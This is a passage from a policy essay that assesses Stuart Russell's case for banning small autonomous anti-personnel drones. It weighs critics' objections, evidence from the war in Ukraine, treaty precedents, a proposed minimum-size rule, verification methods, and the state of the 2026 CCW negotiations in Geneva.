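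The timings are less damning than Scott thought. Ten members of the audience shared about seven minutes, and by his own table nearly two-thirds of that went to three people who worked in defence: an air commodore, the head of the AI laboratory at the government's defence research agency, and a director at Fujitsu's defence business. Russell was also giving a lecture, so he could be expected to do most of the talking. Scott wanted the speaker's position declared at the start. In its description of the Radio 4 episode, *AI in warfare*, the BBC does say that Russell is "arguing for a system of global control". The BBC also made a companion programme for Radio 4, *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, in which Ulrike Franke, who studies the future of warfare at the European Council on Foreign Relations, discussed the lecture's subject.

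Scott's other complaint has more substance. He argued that, besides supply, Russell left out AI's use in maintenance, in sorting data from thousands of sensors, and in helping commanders by listing their options and estimating the outcome of each. A listener who heard only Russell would think that AI in war means killer drones. Yet Russell had told Crowder in 2017 that AI was useful for intelligence analysis, logistics, planning and missile defence, and that he did not want to ban it from the military.

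But the most likely use of a technology needn't be the most dangerous one. Even if armies put AI into a thousand supply lorries for every armed drone, Russell's argument about the drones would still hold. Scott partly accepts this, granting that Russell isn't wrong about the risks and calling his ethical position worthy of respect. But he unfairly describes Russell as wanting to stop all research in the field. Russell told the Lords committee that a ban should apply to the physical weapons, not to software development.

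Scott quotes a Breaking Defense article about the mud, dust and ditches that defeat ground robots to show how badly AI copes with the front line. But the same passage notes that drones have a much simpler problem because they fly through empty air. This also weakens Scott's case against Russell, because the weapon Russell fears most is a drone.

### What the war in Ukraine has shown

Scott expected AI to matter more in supply chains than in "slaughterbots" for the foreseeable future. Within a few years, small drones had become the main killers in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the two countries have deployed millions of them and that commanders attribute as much as 70 to 80% of casualties to them. The article also mentions $500 machines that can destroy $5 million rocket launchers.

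Scharre's doubt about mass production therefore looks misplaced, at least for small armed drones in general. Governments at war will build them by the million. But they have built them to fight enemy armies, not as weapons of mass destruction, so events have supported only the part of that assumption that Russell needs, which is that governments will mass-produce the drones.

The price also provides a check on the film's claim that $25 million could buy enough drones to kill half a city. At $500 each, $25 million would buy 50,000 drones. If one in ten killed somebody, 5,000 people would die, which is more than died in the attacks of 11 September 2001 but far fewer than half the people in any large city. Killing half a million people with the same money would require 500,000 drones at $50 each, every one of which killed somebody.

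Human pilots seem to have done most of the killing so far. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes the drones as only "beginning to operate with greater degrees of autonomy". When Russell discussed Ukraine with the Lords committee in 2023, he talked about human-piloted quadcopters that dropped grenades into trenches or found targets for artillery. This supports Scharre and Russell about equally. Cheap drones have proved deadly without autonomy, but it took a state at war to find and train the pilots, and Russell expects autonomy to remove that limit.

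The shift to autonomy may be gradual. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that autonomy was arriving in weapons as it has in cars, which had automatic braking and lane-keeping long before anyone could remove the steering wheel. A government might end up with an autonomous swarm without ever deciding to build one, by adding software to a fleet it had bought for human pilots.

Scharre sounds more worried than he did in 2017. After the Ukrainian company Saker's drone went into service, he warned in an article excerpted by CNAS (2024) that the window to regulate autonomous weapons was "closing fast". He still disagrees with the film, because he fears a war that moves too fast for people to control rather than terrorists with swarms. But the phrase "very much science fiction" no longer fits small drones that find their own targets.

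Russell's timetable hasn't been very accurate either. In 2017 he guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. He later recalled that in 2015 his robotics colleagues had estimated "18 months, tops", while arms-control groups were saying 20 to 30 years. In 2023 he told the Lords committee that most people in AI were surprised at how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived. He put this down partly to officials' fear of breaking the laws of war and partly to the best researchers' refusal to work on them. Both reasons are about institutions, which is what Scharre had said the disagreement was about.

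Writing in the newsletter AI Frontiers in July, Choussat (2026) revived the claim that drones could serve as weapons of mass destruction and argued that most of the technology for a real slaughterbot is already at the front. Choussat's examples are reconnaissance drones and a Russian weapon that Choussat calls semi-autonomous. These show that the parts exist, which Scharre had already granted in 2017, but nobody has yet shown them working together in a small, cheap machine that hunts people by the thousand.

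The evidence on defences is mixed. Engineers have built some of the countermeasures that Scharre had in mind. In 2021 the American company Fortem tested a drone that hunts other drones, and Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes it chasing a single target over the Utah desert with help from ground radar. A swarm would be a much harder test. Commanders in Ukraine say that drones still cause most of the casualties among soldiers who expect them and have jammers, nets and guns to use against them. That doesn't show how many drones the defences stopped, but it suggests that chicken wire would protect civilians poorly when they have no warning.

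The two assumptions about terrorists remain untested at the scale that matters. Armed groups have plenty of drones, as Scharre predicted, but none is known to have launched a thousand at once, with or without pilots. Russell could answer that they haven't had the chance, because factories have mostly made drones for human pilots and the armies at war have used them up. A better test will come when the fighting in Ukraine stops and Ukrainian manufacturers, with more autonomous models to sell, start looking for other customers.

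## Whether a treaty can draw the line

Negotiators have already drawn a line close to Russell's, in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, often called the Ottawa Convention. The treaty bans mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. It does not ban mines designed for vehicles, even though vehicles carry people. Most governments joined, though Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear Russia.

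The treaty's members have never agreed on whether its wording bans anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. Some members judge a mine by what the manufacturer designed it to do, and others by whether it explodes when someone steps on it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction. The 2012 text let American forces use human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. The 2023 revision simply allows such weapons to engage "materiel targets". But neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people. Weapons outside the permitted categories need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, so Russell's description of the 2012 policy as a prohibition was too strong. Still, the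 directive separates missile defence from anti-personnel weapons in one clause, which undercuts the claim that no workable definition could exempt Phalanx.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to make the distinction binding. In a working paper for the final session of the CCW's expert group, which opened on 31 August 2026, ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a missile or a tank, but not a school that soldiers are using. Phalanx could still shoot down missiles, and the Harpy could still attack radars. The words "or used" also avoid the argument about fuses, because the ban would cover a drone sold for destroying trucks if its owner sends it after people.

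The Red Cross proposal would ban weapons according to what they target, regardless of how many there are, so it would cover a fixed sentry gun as well as a swarm. Russell could accept that, but South Korea might object.

### A minimum size

In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited a small group, including AI researchers and military, arms-control and diplomatic experts, to his house in Boston. Some supported autonomous weapons and others opposed them, and they met to look for a compromise. Russell, who was there, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that they seemed to be making no progress until they considered a ban based on size. It would require any autonomous weapon to exceed a minimum weight and carry a minimum amount of explosive, which would rule out small anti-personnel drones.

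Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. An engineer in Russia had devised a musket ball that exploded inside its victim, and the country's diplomats, fearing an arms race, called a meeting of governments. Those governments agreed to give up exploding projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. (Russell has also described the limit as 400 grams of explosive, but it applies to the whole projectile.) Artillery shells stayed legal because they could destroy buildings, whereas a small exploding bullet was mainly useful against people.

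Russell says that the ban holds "at least approximately" to this day. The qualification is needed because air forces have long fired explosive shells much lighter than 400 grams at aircraft, and only a narrower rule against shooting people with bullets that explode inside them has lasted. That rule depends on whether the target is a person or an object rather than on the projectile's weight, which weakens the declaration as a precedent for a weight limit.

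On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell suggested a minimum payload of 5 or 20 kilograms. Either figure would ban the Kargu-2, which carries about 1.4 kilograms of explosive, and allow the Harpy, which carries about 23. Russell estimates that a tiny quadcopter needs only three grams to kill someone at close range. A million of those would carry three tonnes of explosive and, he thinks, fit into one shipping container. With a five-kilogram minimum, a million drones would carry at least 5,000 tonnes, and their owner would have to buy, store and launch machines big enough to lift it, so the rule would make such large numbers impractical without setting a limit on them.

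Russell argues that the compromise would eliminate swarms as weapons of mass destruction while letting the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft without fear of a surprise from one another. Kallenborn thought their armed forces also had a selfish reason to agree, because cheap drones threaten expensive ships and planes. He cited a study at the Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked an American destroyer and about four typically got through. But four of the eight were Israeli Harops, which are close relatives of the Harpy and probably heavy enough to stay legal under the compromise.

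Russell considers the compromise better than nothing but "far from ideal". Governments that signed it would in effect accept that a machine may decide whom to kill, provided it is large enough. He expects manufacturers to keep pushing the limit with cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market to appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. Armies may not use even the irritant gases in war that many countries allow their police to use.

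A minimum size alone would also recreate the missile-defence problem, because it would ban small autonomous drones that bring down other drones, which are as defensive as Phalanx. Russell avoids this by proposing to ban only small *anti-personnel* weapons, but inspectors would then need a way to tell what a small drone attacks.

### What an inspector could check

Russell worked for more than a decade on verifying the nuclear test-ban treaty. His plan would not restrict software, partly because owners can change it easily. He told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a factory could show inspectors a stock of human-piloted drones and reprogramme them as soon as the inspectors had gone.

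Russell would therefore regulate human-piloted drones as well. Their makers would have to leave a physical gap between the onboard computer and the circuits that drop the grenade or launch the missile, so that only a signal from the pilot could fire the weapon and new software alone could not make the drone autonomous. On the podcast he admitted that a cheat could replace the pilot at base with an AI system, though the drones would be slower to respond and easier to jam. So he would also have inspectors compare the number of drones with the number of pilot stations, because an army with 200 million drones and five stations obviously does not intend to have people pilot them.

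Both checks suit drones that return from their missions, but many of the small drones in Ukraine fly into their targets and explode. A pilot who uses ten a day needs 300 for a month, so a large stock per pilot proves little. The physical gap is also less effective for these drones, because one that explodes on impact needs its computer only to steer. The pilot could arm the charge at take-off and leave the rest to the software. A treaty could require the pilot to wait until the last moment to send the arming signal, but the drone would then still need a radio link, which enemies can jam. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

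Russell takes his other safeguard from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical company can't ship 500 tons of a weapons precursor to a stranger, he told Crowder, and drone makers should likewise have to verify their customers and report orders above a certain size. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, he also asked manufacturers to fit kill switches and geofencing, which keeps a drone out of forbidden areas. He wanted intelligence agencies to look for people stockpiling components or building assembly lines. These measures would work best against terrorists, because an order for 50,000 quadcopters would stand out if it came from a private customer but not if it came from a government at war.

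Kallenborn was more hopeful about gathering evidence after an attack. Some drones in any large swarm would crash or fail, and investigators could take them apart. If thousands flew together, investigators could also infer that no human crew had chosen all the targets. He pointed out that the world reacted to Syria's use of sarin without having inspected the factories. But he doubted that this approach would do much once two major powers were at war.

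An inspector couldn't learn from any of these checks whether a drone attacks vehicles or people, and a single drone can do both. The Kargu-2 carries a large enough charge for either. The difference between anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines is usually in the fuse, which an inspector can test, but for a drone it may be a list of targets in the computer's memory, which the owner can change in a moment.

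Russell's position is inconsistent here. If inspectors ignore the software, they cannot verify what a drone looks for, so a ban on targeting people has to work mainly as a rule about use. Such a rule is still worth having. The ban on attacking civilians is also a rule about use, and investigators can enforce it with wreckage, video and witnesses. But a rule about use won't stop a factory from stockpiling drones that could hunt people after a software update. Inspectors can at least weigh a drone and its warhead, which is a better argument for a minimum size than the ones Russell gives. To work, the limit would have to cover small autonomous drones whatever their stated target, perhaps with an exemption for interceptors that carry no explosive and catch other drones in nets.

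### Home-made weapons and legal loopholes

Scharre objected in 2017 that a ban would not stop people from improvising autonomous weapons, and that it might not even cover the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

Russell concedes that he sees no obvious way to prevent people from improvising small numbers of autonomous weapons. He expected the deaths in a typical atrocity to rise from tens to hundreds, and on the podcast he imagined twenty or thirty drones exploding above a football stadium. For him, the purpose of a ban is to keep mass-produced weapons off the market.

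Kallenborn cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, as an example of what happens without a commercial market for a weapon. The cult had about a billion dollars and had earlier tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, but a member who fell into a vat of what it believed was the toxin climbed out unharmed. Russell replied that such groups struggle partly because no company sells biological or chemical weapons, whereas companies already sell autonomous ones. His point is fair, but growing a toxin is also harder than programming a drone, so a ban on drones would probably hinder terrorists less than the lack of a market for toxins does.

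The record of earlier bans is mixed. Syria obtained chemical weapons, but its government had to use shell companies and other deceptions to get the materials. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that had no inspections. Russell accepts the American position that a treaty without verification may not be in the country's interest if others are going to cheat.

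In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre also warned that bans tied to a particular technology don't always last well. Early rules against poison gas covered gas fired in artillery shells, so in the First World War the Germans released it from canisters instead. This counts against a five-kilogram limit, since someone will build a legal drone that weighs slightly more and releases several small bombs. It counts much less against a ban on targeting people, which doesn't depend on the machine's design.

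Scharre also took the argument from landmines seriously. Armies could in theory have marked their minefields and cleared them afterwards, but many scattered mines from the air, so campaigners sought to ban the weapon altogether. He called the same reasoning about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible", but did not adopt it himself.

The owners of the drones in the film choose the victims in advance, by face or by profile. A lawyer could argue that people had selected the targets and that the drones merely found them. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group, mostly closes this loophole by also covering weapons whose target parameters a person has set.

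### Geneva in 2026

The December draft does not ban autonomous attacks on people as such. A weapon can count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its owner uses it only to damage objects, so the definition covers both Phalanx and a swarm of anti-personnel drones. The draft's prohibitions cover weapons that nobody could use lawfully and attacks on civilians, both of which existing law already forbids.

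One measure in the draft would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Its stated purpose is to protect civilians, and it is only one of several by which states "should" keep control. Only a very literal reader might find Russell's line there, on the grounds that a soldier is not an object. The draft comes closer to Russell on numbers, since GGE on LAWS also proposed limits on how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, for how long and over what area. The draft allows certain types of weapon to be excluded later, so missile defence could be exempted.

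The group revised the text before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that the text had lost important paragraphs. The Red Cross was still asking for a ban on targeting people when that session opened, and the group is unlikely to have added one under those conditions.

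Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu, insisted that the report set no new legal standards and should not become a step towards a treaty. The United States had also argued that existing law was enough, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

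Supporters of a treaty were in the majority when the full CCW conference met in November. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took this as evidence of broad support for controls. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the rest. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

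After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, governments agreed to spend up to two years developing rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that these could be legally binding or optional. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse". In December 2017, Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than 50%, and the new timetable runs a year beyond that ten-year period.

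If the talks in Geneva fail, Russell would seek a treaty elsewhere. The UN General Assembly adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after a body that needed consensus failed to, and campaigners won the mine treaty outside the UN. But the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. Russell's argument is about mass production, and a treaty without the countries that make the most drones would leave most of the factories unrestricted.
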